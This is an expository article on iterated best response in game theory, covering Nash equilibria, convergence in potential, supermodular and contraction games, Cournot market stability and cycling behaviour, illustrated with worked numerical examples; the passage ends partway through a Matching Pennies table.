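# Iterated best response: how it finds equilibria in games, and why it can stop at a locally optimal one

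## Best responses, Nash equilibria and the iterated procedure

Iterated best response is a procedure in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several parties do. It starts from an arbitrary set of strategies, one for each party. One party switches to the strategy that gives it the best outcome against the others' current strategies, then another does the same, and so on until no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium. The idea goes back to an 1838 account of competing firms, and computer scientists now use the procedure as an algorithm for finding equilibria.

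A Nash equilibrium can be a poor result for every player, even when all the players want the same thing. No player can improve the result by changing strategy alone, but two players changing together might reach a much better one. In its usual form, iterated best response changes one strategy at a time, so it cannot make that joint change.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

*An Introduction to Game Theory* (Hajek, 2018) defines a game by its players, each player's set of strategies, and each player's payoff function, which gives a number for every combination of strategies. For example, two friends, Ruth and Omar, have agreed to meet for coffee but forgot to say where. Each goes to café A or café B, and neither can phone the other. If both go to A, the better café, each gets a payoff of 10. If both go to B, each gets 6. If they miss each other, each gets 0. Their payoffs are always equal,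 so the table needs only one number per cell.

| | Omar goes to A | Omar goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes to A | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth goes to B | 0 | 6 |

A pair such as (A, B) lists Ruth's choice first, so here she sits at A while he sits at B.

In this game a strategy is the name of a café. In general, it is a player's complete plan, which gives a move for every situation the player can observe. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) gives the example of an instruction to buy 100 shares if a company's stock falls below $10 and otherwise to buy none. The instruction is a single choice, even though the trading may stretch over weeks. When play has many steps, researchers usually call such a plan a policy. A policy pair is one policy for each of two players, judged together.

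A pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, as when Ruth tosses a coin to decide where to go. Players randomise independently, and each tries to maximise their expected payoff. If Ruth goes to A with probability p and Omar goes there with probability q, each has an expected payoff of 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q).

The sizes of the payoffs matter when players randomise. As long as everybody uses pure strategies and knows what the others will do, payoffs only rank the outcomes, as Osborne stresses, so replacing 10 with 100 would leave the friends' preferences unchanged. When the friends randomise, a payoff of 100 would make café A worth trying even with a much smaller chance of finding the other person there.

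### Best responses and Nash equilibria

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Write sᵢ for the strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, Sᵢ for the set of strategies open to player i, and uᵢ for that player's payoff function. The set of best responses is then

Bᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = arg max uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ), with x ranging over Sᵢ.

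"Arg max" stands for the strategies that reach the maximum, not the maximum itself, and there may be several. If Omar goes to A with probability q, Ruth expects 10q from going to A and 6(1 − q) from going to B. Her best response is A when q is above 3/8 and B when q is below it. At exactly 3/8, she expects 3.75 from either café, so every strategy, pure or mixed, is a best response.

Ruth never needs to randomise to do as well as possible against a fixed strategy of Omar's. Nash observed in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot beat the best of them. A program that computes best responses can therefore search only pure strategies.

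A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, s is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every x in Sᵢ.

The café game has three Nash equilibria. At (A, A) each friend gets 10, and at (B, B) each gets 6. In both cases, a friend who switched cafés alone would get 0. In the third equilibrium, each friend goes to A with probability 3/8, which makes the other indifferent between the cafés, and each has an expected payoff of 3.75. Ruth and Omar both know that A has the better coffee, but (B, B) is still an equilibrium because each does best by going where the other goes.

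In Osborne's account, equilibrium requires that each player choose rationally given a belief about what the others will do, and that each player's belief be correct. He supposes that players form these beliefs through long experience of the game against changing opponents, so an equilibrium is a steady state that no player has a reason to leave. This does not explain how play reaches an equilibrium in the first place, and iterated best response is one possible explanation.

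The café game is a common-payoff game, meaning that in every outcome all players receive the same payoff. Many similar-looking textbook games are not. In the Stag Hunt, which Osborne takes from a remark of Rousseau's, two hunters get 2 each if both pursue a stag and 1 each if both catch hares. Those two equilibria resemble (A, A) and (B, B), but if only one hunter pursues the stag, he gets 0 while the hare hunter gets 1. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, so they disagree about which equilibrium is better. Ruth and Omar always receive the same payoff, so if they end up with 6 when they could have had 10, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason.

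### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Let s be a set of strategies, one for each player. The best-response map B takes s to the set B(s) of all combinations of the players' best responses to s. A fixed point of B is an s that belongs to B(s), so each strategy in s is a best response to the others. The fixed points of B are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

John Nash used the best-response map to prove that equilibria exist. In his two-page note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), he said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash then applied Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about maps that send each point to a set of points. On a suitable space, such a map must have a fixed point if it meets two conditions, and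 best responses meet both. Any mixture of two best responses to the same strategies is also a best response to them. And if a sequence of best responses approaches a limit, and the strategies they respond to also approach a limit, then the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of those strategies.

Every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which choose among pure strategies at random. With pure strategies alone, there may be no equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would do better by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player shows each side with probability 1/2.

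Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the best-response map has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium, but it doesn't show where that point is, and a player who applied the map repeatedly might never come near it. Nash's 1951 paper gave a different proof, based on a more familiar theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. It uses another map, which shifts probability smoothly towards pure strategies that would do better than the current mixture, and whose fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. If the friends start at (A, B), Ruth would gain 6 by moving to B, so the map adds a weight of 6 on B to her existing weight of 1 on A and rescales, which gives her a probability of 6/7 of going to B. Omar would gain 10 by moving to A, so he now goes there with probability 10/11. One application of the map has nearly swapped their places, and they still miss each other most of the time.

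### The algorithm

A procedure for finding equilibria has to say what happens at each step. Serna (2026), in *Games with pure equilibria*, writes iterated best response as a short loop:

1. Choose a starting strategy for every player.
2. Look for a player whose current strategy is not a best response to the others' current strategies. If there is none, stop.
3. Replace that player's strategy with a best response, leave all the others as they are, and go back to step 2.

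The procedure is attractive because step 3 involves only one player's choice. If two players have a thousand strategies each, there are a million joint plans to compare, but finding a single best response takes at most a thousand comparisons. The reduction is greater in larger problems, and any method that solves a one-player decision problem can find the best response.

Running the loop also requires a starting point, an order of moves, a rule for ties and a stopping test. The starting point may be random, a default, or a guess at what the players already do. The next player to move may be chosen by fixed rotation, at random, or by who has the most to gain. Usually, a player keeps its current strategy unless another is strictly better, and chooses among equally good replacements by some fixed order or by chance. With n players in rotation, the loop can end once n players in a row have kept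 their strategies. When a computer finds best responses only approximately, the loop instead ends when no player could gain more than some small amount by switching, and the result is an approximate equilibrium.

If players move only for a strict gain, the procedure stops exactly at Nash equilibria. When it stops at s, no player has a strictly better strategy against the others, so s is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium, no player can strictly gain by moving, so it stops.

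This does not show that the procedure will stop from a given start, only what it has found if it does.

The second line of the proof fails if a move need not bring a strict gain, as a small example in Nash's 1951 paper shows. Two players each have two strategies, and both receive 1 if they both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. If both choose their second strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 0, since neither can do better alone. Under the strict rule the procedure stays there. If players may also move between equally good strategies, one of them can switch to its first strategy without lowering its payoff, and the other then has a strict gain from following, which brings both to 1. A looser tie rule can therefore let the players leave a bad equilibrium, but it can also keep them switching between equally good strategies forever. A programmer who wants a simple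 stopping test will usually choose the strict rule and accept that the procedure may stop at a bad equilibrium.

Serna also describes the procedure as a walk on a graph. Each combination of pure strategies is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another when one player can get there by switching from a strategy that is not a best response to one that is. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink, a node with no outgoing arrows. The café game has four nodes and four arrows, with (A, B) and (B, A) each having one arrow to (A, A) and one to (B, B). Serna notes that for games in which many players choose routes through a network, the full graph is too large to write out in reasonable time, but computing one improving step is still feasible.

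### Three runs of the café game

Ruth starts at A and Omar at B, so both have 0, and Ruth moves first. Omar is at B, so her best response is B, which gives them 6 each at (B, B). Omar then stays at B because A would give him 0, and Ruth stays for the same reason. The procedure has stopped at a Nash equilibrium with little more than half the available payoff.

If Omar moves first from the same start, he goes to A because Ruth is there. Both then get 10, and neither moves again. Only the order of moves has changed, and it determines whether they get 6 or 10. A rule that picks the player with the most to gain would also have Omar move first, since he would gain 10 and Ruth only 6.

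Both players can also revise at once, each responding to the other's previous choice. Hajek writes this as s(t+1) = B(s(t)), where t counts the rounds. Ruth goes to café B because Omar was there, and Omar goes to café A because Ruth was there, so they still don't meet. In the next round they swap back.

| | Ruth moves first | Omar moves first | Both move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (A, B), payoff 0 | (A, B), payoff 0 | (A, B), payoff 0 |
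| After one step | (B, B), payoff 6 | (A, A), payoff 10 | (B, A), payoff 0 |
| After two steps | (B, B), payoff 6 | (A, A), payoff 10 | (A, B), payoff 0 |
| After that | no change | no change | swapping for ever |

Hajek describes the same endless swap in a game where meeting at either place has a payoff of 1, and attributes it to players chasing each other too quickly. With two players, a simultaneous run can also be seen as two interleaved one-at-a-time runs. Ruth's café in the first round determines Omar's in the second, which determines Ruth's in the third, and so on, and every choice in this chain is A. Omar's first café starts another chain, in which every choice is B. Each chain has settled on a good meeting place, but in any given round Ruth and Omar are following different chains.

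Simultaneous best responses sometimes converge. In another of Hajek's examples, one player has two strategies, one of which is better whatever the other player does. That player adopts the better strategy in the first round and keeps it, the other player responds in the second round, and the pair has reached equilibrium. Both forms have the same stopping points, since a combination of strategies that no player wants to leave is a Nash equilibrium whether players move one at a time or simultaneously. From here on, "iterated best response" means the one-at-a-time form unless stated otherwise.

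None of the three runs reaches the mixed equilibrium, in which both friends go to A with probability 3/8. If the procedure started exactly there, it would stay, because neither friend could do strictly better by changing strategy. If Omar's probability of going to A is even slightly above 3/8, Ruth's best response is to go to A with certainty, and if it is slightly below, her best response is to go to B with certainty.

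### Procedures that resemble it

In a better-response step, the player who moves may switch to any strategy that strictly improves its payoff, even if another would improve it more. In the café game, each player has only two strategies, so any better response is also a best response. With many strategies, a better response is often much easier to find than a best response. The possible stopping points are the same under both rules, because a player has no better response exactly when its current strategy is a best response.

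Gradient ascent on payoffs applies when a strategy consists of numbers that can change gradually, such as Ruth's probability p. Each player changes its own numbers slightly in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, whereas a best response jumps straight to a strategy with the highest payoff. Suppose both friends start at (A, B) and take tiny steps at the same time. At first, Omar's payoff rises at a rate of 10 as he moves towards A, and Ruth's at a rate of 6 as she moves towards B, so he moves faster, she soon reverses direction, and they end at (A, A). When payoffs have several peaks, gradient ascent can stop at a strategy that no small change improves, even though a large change by the same player would, so its stopping point need not be a Nash equilibrium.

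In fictitious play, each player replies to the average of the others' past play instead of their latest move. If the friends start at (A, B), they swap once, to (B, A), just as in the simultaneous procedure. Each has then seen the other at A half the time, which is above the threshold of 3/8, so both go to A and stay there. Hajek describes the method as similar to iterated best response but smoother. He proves that if the averages converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium, but they may not converge.

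A player using a softened best response favours the best strategy but doesn't always choose it. In the common "softmax" form, the player chooses each pure strategy with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ). A small τ gives nearly the exact best response, and a large one gives nearly random choice. With τ = 2 and Omar at B, Ruth goes to B about 95% of the time. Hajek derives the rule by adding a bonus to the payoff for spreading one's choices, equal to τ times their entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The softened reply varies continuously with the other player's strategy, but when such replies settle, they settle near a Nash equilibrium and usually not exactly on it. The friends, for example, would settle on each going to A about 99.3% of the time.

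Level-k reasoning is a model of how people think before they act. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. This amounts to simultaneous best response carried out in the head and stopped after k rounds, so it need not end at an equilibrium. Hajek asked a class of 33 people to name a whole number from 1 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Everyone naming 1 is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing, but only five people named 1. The average was about 22, so the target was just under 15, and the two people who named 15 shared the prize. Someone who started from an average guess near 50 and took two thirds three times would also have named 15.

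### Origins

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot considered two owners of identical springs who sell water in the same market. Each decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. He let the first owner choose an amount, the second choose the most profitable reply, the first reply to that, and so on. He drew this process as a staircase between two curves that converges to the point where they cross. If an owner moves away from that point, Cournot argued, "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude" will bring the owner back.

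For example, suppose two owners sell the same good, the price is 12 minus their total sales, and production costs nothing. An owner alone in the market would sell 6. The second owner's best response to 6 is 3, the first owner's best response to 3 is 4.5, and the second's next response is 3.75. Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium quantity of 4, at which each owner earns 16.

If they agreed to sell 3 each, each would earn 18. Cournot saw this too, and he saw that the agreement would need a formal contract to hold, because either owner could profit for a while by breaking it. In this example, the owner who broke it would raise his earnings from 18 to 20.25. The owners' best joint plan is therefore not an equilibrium, and best responses lead away from it. Ruth and Omar's best joint plan is an equilibrium, so once they are both at A they need no contract to stay there. Their only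 risk is that the procedure stops somewhere else before they reach it.

Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits Cournot with the first clear application of Nash equilibrium in a precise mathematical model, but not with the general concept, which Cournot never separated from his models of particular markets. Later readers objected that once Cournot had shown that one firm's best output depends on the other's, it seemed irrational for a manager to treat the rival's output as fixed while changing his own. Myerson finds the beginning of an answer in the work of Émile Borel in 1921 and John von Neumann in 1928, who treated a strategy as a complete plan for every circumstance. Such a plan already includes a firm's reactions to its rival, so players can choose their plans independently before play begins. The objection still partly applies when iterated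 best response describes people or firms who watch each other adjust, since each should notice that the others will react, but it doesn't apply when a computer works through the replies before anybody plays.

Nash published the general definition and the existence proof in 1950 and 1951, and other mathematicians then studied how to reach an equilibrium. George Brown proposed one method, fictitious play, in 1951. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games, in which a single function of all the strategies rises whenever a player changes strategy to improve its own payoff. If such a game is finite and players best-respond one at a time, the process always stops.

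## Conditions under which the procedure converges

In the potential games that Monderer and Shapley described, every move that raises the mover's payoff also raises one shared function, the potential. In its strictest form, an exact potential P satisfies

uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, s₋ᵢ) = P(x, s₋ᵢ) − P(y, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every two strategies x and y open to that player, and every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies. When one player switches, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

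### Potential games

The procedure stops in every finite potential game. Players move only for a strict gain, so every move raises P, and the procedure can never return to a combination of strategies it has left. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the procedure must eventually stop, and under the strict rule it stops only at a Nash equilibrium. The argument holds for any starting point and any order of moves, and for better responses as well as best ones. It also shows that every such game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but it gives no useful limit on how long the procedure may take.

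A common-payoff game is the simplest case because the shared payoff function is itself a potential function. In the café game, a run that starts at a payoff of 0 rises to 6 or 10, and no later best response can lower it.

Conversely, every exact potential game has the same best responses as a common-payoff game. The equation above implies that uᵢ = P + Qᵢ(s₋ᵢ), where Qᵢ depends only on what the others do. Player i cannot influence Qᵢ, so its best responses are the same as if its payoff were P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Switching to defection always raises a player's payoff by 1, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. When both players go from cooperating to defecting, the potential rises from 0 to 2, but each player's payoff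 falls from 3 to 1. A potential therefore does not measure welfare, as Ermoliev and Flåm (1997) warn in *Learning in Potential Games*.

Matching Pennies has no potential function. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the loser gains 2 by turning over their coin, which makes the other player the loser. After four such moves, both coins show what they showed at the start. A potential function P would have to rise by 8 over these moves, matching the movers' total gain, but it would also have to return to its original value, which is impossible.

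Robert Rosenthal found potentials for what are now called congestion games in 1973. In these games, each player chooses some resources, such as roads, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. To compute the potential, Rosenthal added up each resource's cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users, then summed these totals over all resources.

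For example, three drivers choose between two roads. The old road takes 10 minutes for each car on it, so three cars need 30 minutes each. The new road takes 15 minutes plus 5 for each car on it. If all three start on the old road, one can cut his time from 30 minutes to 20 by switching. Both roads then take 20 minutes, and a second driver who switched would need 25, so the procedure stops. Rosenthal's sum falls from 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 to (10 + 20) + 20 = 50. This drop equals the 10 minutes that the driver saved, so the negative of the sum is an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley later proved that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game.

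Kukushkin (2014), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, describes these games in another way. Players take part in projects, and each project gives all its participants the same amount. A player's payoff is the sum of the amounts from its own projects, and P is the sum over all projects, counting each project once. When a player changes strategy, only its own projects change value, so P and the player's payoff change by the same amount. Every game with an exact potential has this form.

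### Weaker potentials and random order

The proof only requires P to rise with each move, by any amount. With an ordinal potential, P rises exactly when the mover's payoff does. With a best-response potential, the strategies that maximise P for a player are the same as those that maximise the player's payoff, but P can rise, fall or stay the same when a player improves their payoff without playing a best response.

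Kukushkin's "Cournot potential" is more general and needs no numbers. It is any consistent ranking of strategy combinations in which every best-response move leads to a higher-ranked one. In a finite game, such a ranking exists exactly when best-response moves cannot cycle. If they cannot, each combination can be ranked above all those from which best responses lead to it.

A game can have cycles of better responses, in which players switch to any strategy that raises their payoff, but no cycles of best responses. Suppose both players in Matching Pennies can also walk away with 5, whatever the other does. A loser playing better responses may still turn over his coin to raise his payoff from −1 to 1, and the two can cycle forever. If they play best responses, each walks away at his first move.

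In a weakly acyclic game, best responses can cycle, but from every starting point some sequence of them leads to an equilibrium. Suppose an umpire watches Matching Pennies and can call the game off, which gives both players 0 whatever their coins show. The umpire gets 1 for calling it off when both coins show heads, −1 for calling it off when they show anything else, and 0 for letting it go on. The player who wants the coins to match moves first, then the player who wants them to differ, then the umpire. The second player always switches to tails when both coins show heads, so the umpire never calls the game off and the best responses keep cycling.

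If the next player to move is chosen at random, the umpire will eventually move while both coins show heads. He then calls the game off, and no player can gain by changing strategy. The same reasoning covers every finite weakly acyclic game, provided that players also choose at random between equally good replies. Let L be a number of moves within which an equilibrium can be reached from any starting point, and let p be the smallest probability, over all starting points, of reaching one within L moves. The probability that the procedure is still running after kL moves is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

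*Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* lists all finite games of perfect information as weakly acyclic games whose best responses can cycle. In these games, players move in turn and see every earlier move. The paper also shows that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when some rule that forbids certain moves guarantees convergence. In the umpire's game, the procedure converges if the umpire goes first whenever both coins show heads.

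### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game each player's strategies run from low to high, and raising one's own strategy becomes more attractive when the others raise theirs. When each strategy is a single number, the condition is

uᵢ(x′, s′₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, s′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ)

whenever x′ is higher than x and no player's strategy in s′₋ᵢ is lower than in s₋ᵢ. Donald Topkis analysed such games in 1979, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied them widely in economics in 1990.

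Suppose all players start at their lowest strategies and choose the lowest best response when there are several. The first mover can only go up or stay. A move up makes higher strategies more attractive to the others, so they too can only go up or stay, and the same holds for every later move. In a finite game, the players must eventually stop. They also cannot pass any equilibrium e, because while everyone is at or below their strategy in e, each player's lowest best response is no higher than that player's strategy in e. The procedure therefore stops at the lowest equilibrium. By the same argument in reverse, players who start at their highest strategies and choose the highest best response come down to the highest equilibrium.

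For example, five friends decide whether to join a messaging service. One will join regardless, one if at least one other friend has joined, one if at least two have, and the remaining two only if all four others have. Starting from nobody, three join and the process stops. If all five start as members, nobody leaves. These two outcomes are the only equilibria.

The guarantee does not cover starting points in between. Ana, Ben and Carl each decide whether to wear a tie. Ana wants to match Carl, Ben wants to match Ana, and Carl wants to match Ben. The game is supermodular, and everybody wearing a tie and nobody wearing one are both equilibria. Suppose only Ana starts with a tie and they move in the order Ben, Ana, Carl. Ben puts one on, Ana takes hers off, and Carl puts one on. Then Ben takes his off, Ana puts hers back on, and Carl takes his off. Only Ana has a tie again, so the cycle repeats.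 If Ana had moved first, she would have taken hers off and the process would have stopped.

Such cycles depend on one-sided influence, since Ben responds to Ana but she does not respond to him. Kukushkin describes a potential that rules out such cycles when each player responds to a weighted sum of the others' actions, the best response rises with that sum, and any two players have the same weight in each other's sums. The weights can be negative, so his result also covers games in which more activity by one player makes the others do less, as often happens among competing firms.

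### Contraction and the Cournot duopoly

In Cournot's market with two firms and a price of 12 minus total sales, a firm's best response is 6 − q/2 when the other sells q. This falls as q rises, so the game is not supermodular as it stands. It becomes supermodular if one firm's strategy is measured as the quantity it sells and the other's as the amount by which its sales fall short of some maximum. This doesn't work with three firms, because at least two of them must be measured the same way.

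A more direct reason for convergence is that the best response halves any difference in q. A map that multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction. Repeating it leads from any starting point toward the same fixed point. There can be only one, because a contraction would bring two fixed points closer together, but fixed points don't move. This is why the owners approach the equilibrium quantity of 4 both when they take turns and when both start at 0 and revise simultaneously.

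When two players move in turn, their responses need to shrink distances only in combination, not individually. *Best response algorithms in ratio-bounded games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2020) gives a bound λᵢ on how strongly each player's best response reacts to the other's strategy, and the procedure converges if λ₁λ₂ is below 1. One player's response may therefore change by more than the other's strategy did, provided the other player reacts weakly enough. For payoffs of the form −aᵢxᵢ² + dᵢx₁x₂, with or without linear terms, λᵢ = |dᵢ|/(2aᵢ). In the Cournot example both a and |d| are 1, so each λᵢ is 1/2, and the error falls to a quarter of its previous size each time both owners have moved.

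The café game cannot meet the contraction condition because it has three equilibria, but a game with only one equilibrium can also fail it. *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) gives an example in which the player who chooses x receives −x² + 4xy and the player who chooses y receives −y² + 6xy. The best responses are x = 2y and y = 3x, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 0. If the first player starts at x = 1, the second responds with 3, the first with 6, the second with 18, and the choices keep growing without limit.

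This game has a weighted potential, P = xy − x²/4 − y²/6, so the gain of the player who moves is a fixed positive multiple of the change in P. P rises from 1.25 to 7.5 to 45 as the players move away from equilibrium. In a finite game it would eventually have to stop rising, but here each player can choose any real number, so P can keep rising.

Caruso and colleagues make the process converge by having one player move away from its best response. After the second player has replied, the first player's best response is 6x, but it instead moves from x to 1.15x − 0.15 × 6x, which is x/4. Each round then brings x closer to 0, although both players would earn more if they moved away from 0 together.

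### Three or more firms

If n firms sell the same good and the price is still 12 minus total sales, each firm's best response is 6 minus half of what the others sell together. In equilibrium each sells 12/(n + 1). Suppose every firm starts above that amount by the same error e and all revise simultaneously. For each firm, the others' total is too high by (n − 1)e, so it lowers its own output to (n − 1)e/2 below the equilibrium. Each round therefore multiplies the error by −1/2 with two firms, by −1 with three and by −3/2 with four.

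| Simultaneous rounds | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.625 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.0625 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.90625 |
| Equilibrium output per firm | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

With four firms, the swings grow until output hits zero, and then all four firms alternate between producing 0 and 6. Economists usually credit Theocharis with this result, published in 1960. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*, summarise it by saying that the market is stable with two sellers, oscillates with three and is unstable with more. Tord Palander had already made the argument in 1939, according to Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008) in *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered*.

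The instability comes from the timing of the moves. If three firms start at 0 and move in turn, they choose 6, 3 and 1.5, then 3.75, 3.375 and about 2.44, and they approach 3 each. Monderer and Shapley showed that a Cournot market with linear demand has an exact potential. In this example it is

P = 12Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ² − Σqᵢqⱼ,

where the last sum counts each pair of firms once. The terms that contain qᵢ add up to firm i's profit. When the firms move in turn, P goes from 0 to 36, 45 and 47.25, and it tends to its maximum of 54. When all three jump from 0 to 6 together, each expects to raise P by 36, but the formula gives 0 again, because each calculation assumed that the other two would stay put.

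Simultaneous moves can also converge if they are small. Villanova and colleagues report that McManus and Quandt (1961) let each firm adjust continuously, at a speed proportional to the gap between its current output and its best response. If the outputs of all n firms differ from equilibrium by the same error e, each firm's gap is (n + 1)e/2 in the opposite direction, so the error shrinks for any number of firms.

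### Infinite strategy sets

Cournot's firms can choose any quantity, so their moves need not run out, and P may rise forever in smaller and smaller steps. If each player's strategies form a closed and bounded set and P is continuous, then P has an upper bound, and the combinations visited must keep returning close to at least one point. A proof of convergence must still show that such points are equilibria.

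For two players, Kukushkin proves convergence under the condition on limits of best responses that Nash used in his existence proof. With three players the result fails, even in a common-payoff game. Kukushkin's counterexample comes from Powell's 1973 work on minimisation algorithms. Three players each choose a number from −2 to 2, and all receive x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ minus the sum of the squared distances from each number to the range −1 to 1.

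Suppose the three players start at (1.8, −1.4, 1.2) and move in rotation. Player 1's best response is −1.1, player 2's is then 1.05 and player 3's is −1.025. After three more moves they are at about (1.01, −1.01, 1.00). Each player's number keeps changing sign forever while its absolute value approaches 1. Their shared payoff rises at every move, from −2.88 towards −1. They would get 0 if all three chose 0, and 9 if all three chose 2.

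It is never the turn of the player with the most to gain. After the first move, player 3 could raise the payoff from −1.67 to 5.37, but player 2 moves next, and player 2's small improvement removes player 3's opportunity and creates a similar one for player 1. A different order would help. Kukushkin proves that, under the same continuity conditions, for any number of players and any starting point, some order of moves leads towards equilibrium. In his proof, each move is the available one that raises the potential most.

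Regular rotation is also enough if best responses are unique, both during the run and at the points it approaches. Cournot's firms converge for this reason. Powell's game doesn't meet this condition, because a player is indifferent between all numbers from −1 to 1 when the other two players' numbers cancel out, and the run approaches such points. Ermoliev and Flåm claimed that best responses approach equilibrium in any order whenever a potential exists. Their proof assumes that a round of best responses raises the potential unless the players can stay where they are, and ties like those in Powell's game violate this assumption. They also prove convergence when each player's payoff includes a penalty that grows with the square of each change. In Powell's game, such a penalty would discourage a jump from 1 to −1 that brings almost no gain.

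These failures matter less for computation than they seem to. Kukushkin points out that if Powell's players could choose only from a finite list of numbers, every run would end at an equilibrium. The run above also depends on a carefully chosen starting point, although Powell gave a more complicated example that fails from a whole region of starting points.

### Continuous adjustment in potential games

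Players may also shift gradually between mixed strategies. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, study the rule

dx/dt = BR(x) − x,

under which all players continuously move their mixed strategies towards their current best responses. They prove that in almost every finite potential game, and from almost every start, this process converges to a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. Common-payoff games themselves have zero volume among potential games, so they might all have been exceptions, but a companion paper by the same researchers covers them separately.

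The hard part is showing that the process rarely ends at a mixed equilibrium. At a distance d from one, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to d, but it differs from its value at the equilibrium by at most a constant multiple of d². A path that ends there must therefore arrive in finite time. The process also cannot take a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume in finite time. A typical potential game has only finitely many equilibria, so the set of starting points that lead to mixed ones has zero volume.

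The café game illustrates the exceptions. Let p and q again be the probabilities that Ruth and Omar go to café A. If p is below 3/8 and q is above it, Ruth moves towards A and Omar towards B, and whoever crosses 3/8 first makes the other turn back. They reach 3/8 at the same moment only if they start on the line 3p + 5q = 3. If p is above 3/8 and q is below it, the corresponding line is 5p + 3q = 3. From anywhere else except the mixed equilibrium itself, they end up together at A or B.

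### Speed of convergence on networks

Exponential convergence can still be slow. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who each provide something that their neighbours also enjoy, such as heating in a block of flats. Each chooses an activity level between 0 and 1, and the best response is

xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ × the sum of the neighbours' activity),

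where δ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's activity replaces one's own. The game has the same best responses as a potential game. At each step one random player updates.

With two neighbours who take turns, each move multiplies the error by δ. Cutting the error to a thousandth of its starting size takes about 10 moves when δ is 0.5 and nearly 700 when it is 0.99. When δ is 1, any two levels that add up to 1 are in equilibrium, so a single reply is enough to reach one.

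For larger networks, Misiak and Dziubiński prove that the speed of convergence near an equilibrium depends on λ, the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which active players are neighbours. If δ is below 1/|λ|, a run that starts close enough converges, and each step multiplies the error by about 1 − (1 + δλ)/n, where n is the number of players. As δ approaches 1/|λ|, this factor approaches 1 and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow. The Cournot market fits this model if output is measured in units of 6, every firm is a neighbour of every other and δ is 1/2. Then λ is −1 and the threshold 1/|λ| is 1, so the equilibrium is stable under random one-at-a-time moves with any number of firms.

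The eigenvalues do not determine how long a whole run takes. A star of five players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one isolated player, but in simulations with ten runs at each value of δ, the ring became much slower near δ = 1/2 and the star did not.

Most of the evidence about whole runs comes from such simulations, which point to "reshuffles" as a major cause of delay. Suppose five players stand in a row and δ is 0.99. The players in the two end pairs may slowly settle at about 0.5 each while the middle player does nothing. Once they have nearly settled, their combined activity is slightly too low to keep the middle player idle. The middle player then becomes active, and the row moves to an equilibrium in which only the first, third and fifth players contribute. A program that stops when nobody would change by more than some small amount may end the run before the reshuffle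 and report the first pattern as an equilibrium.

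## Cycles, random games and very long runs

In many games outside the classes described so far, iterated best response never stops. Even in a potential game, where it must stop, the run may be too long to finish.

### The cycle in Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, suppose Mia wins if the coins match and Dan wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If both coins start on heads, the run goes as follows.

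| Step | Who moves | Mia's coin | Dan's coin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | heads | heads | Mia |
| 1 | Dan | heads | tails | Dan |
| 2 | Mia | tails | tails | Mia |
| 3 | Dan | tails | heads | Dan |
| 4 | Mia | heads | heads | Mia |

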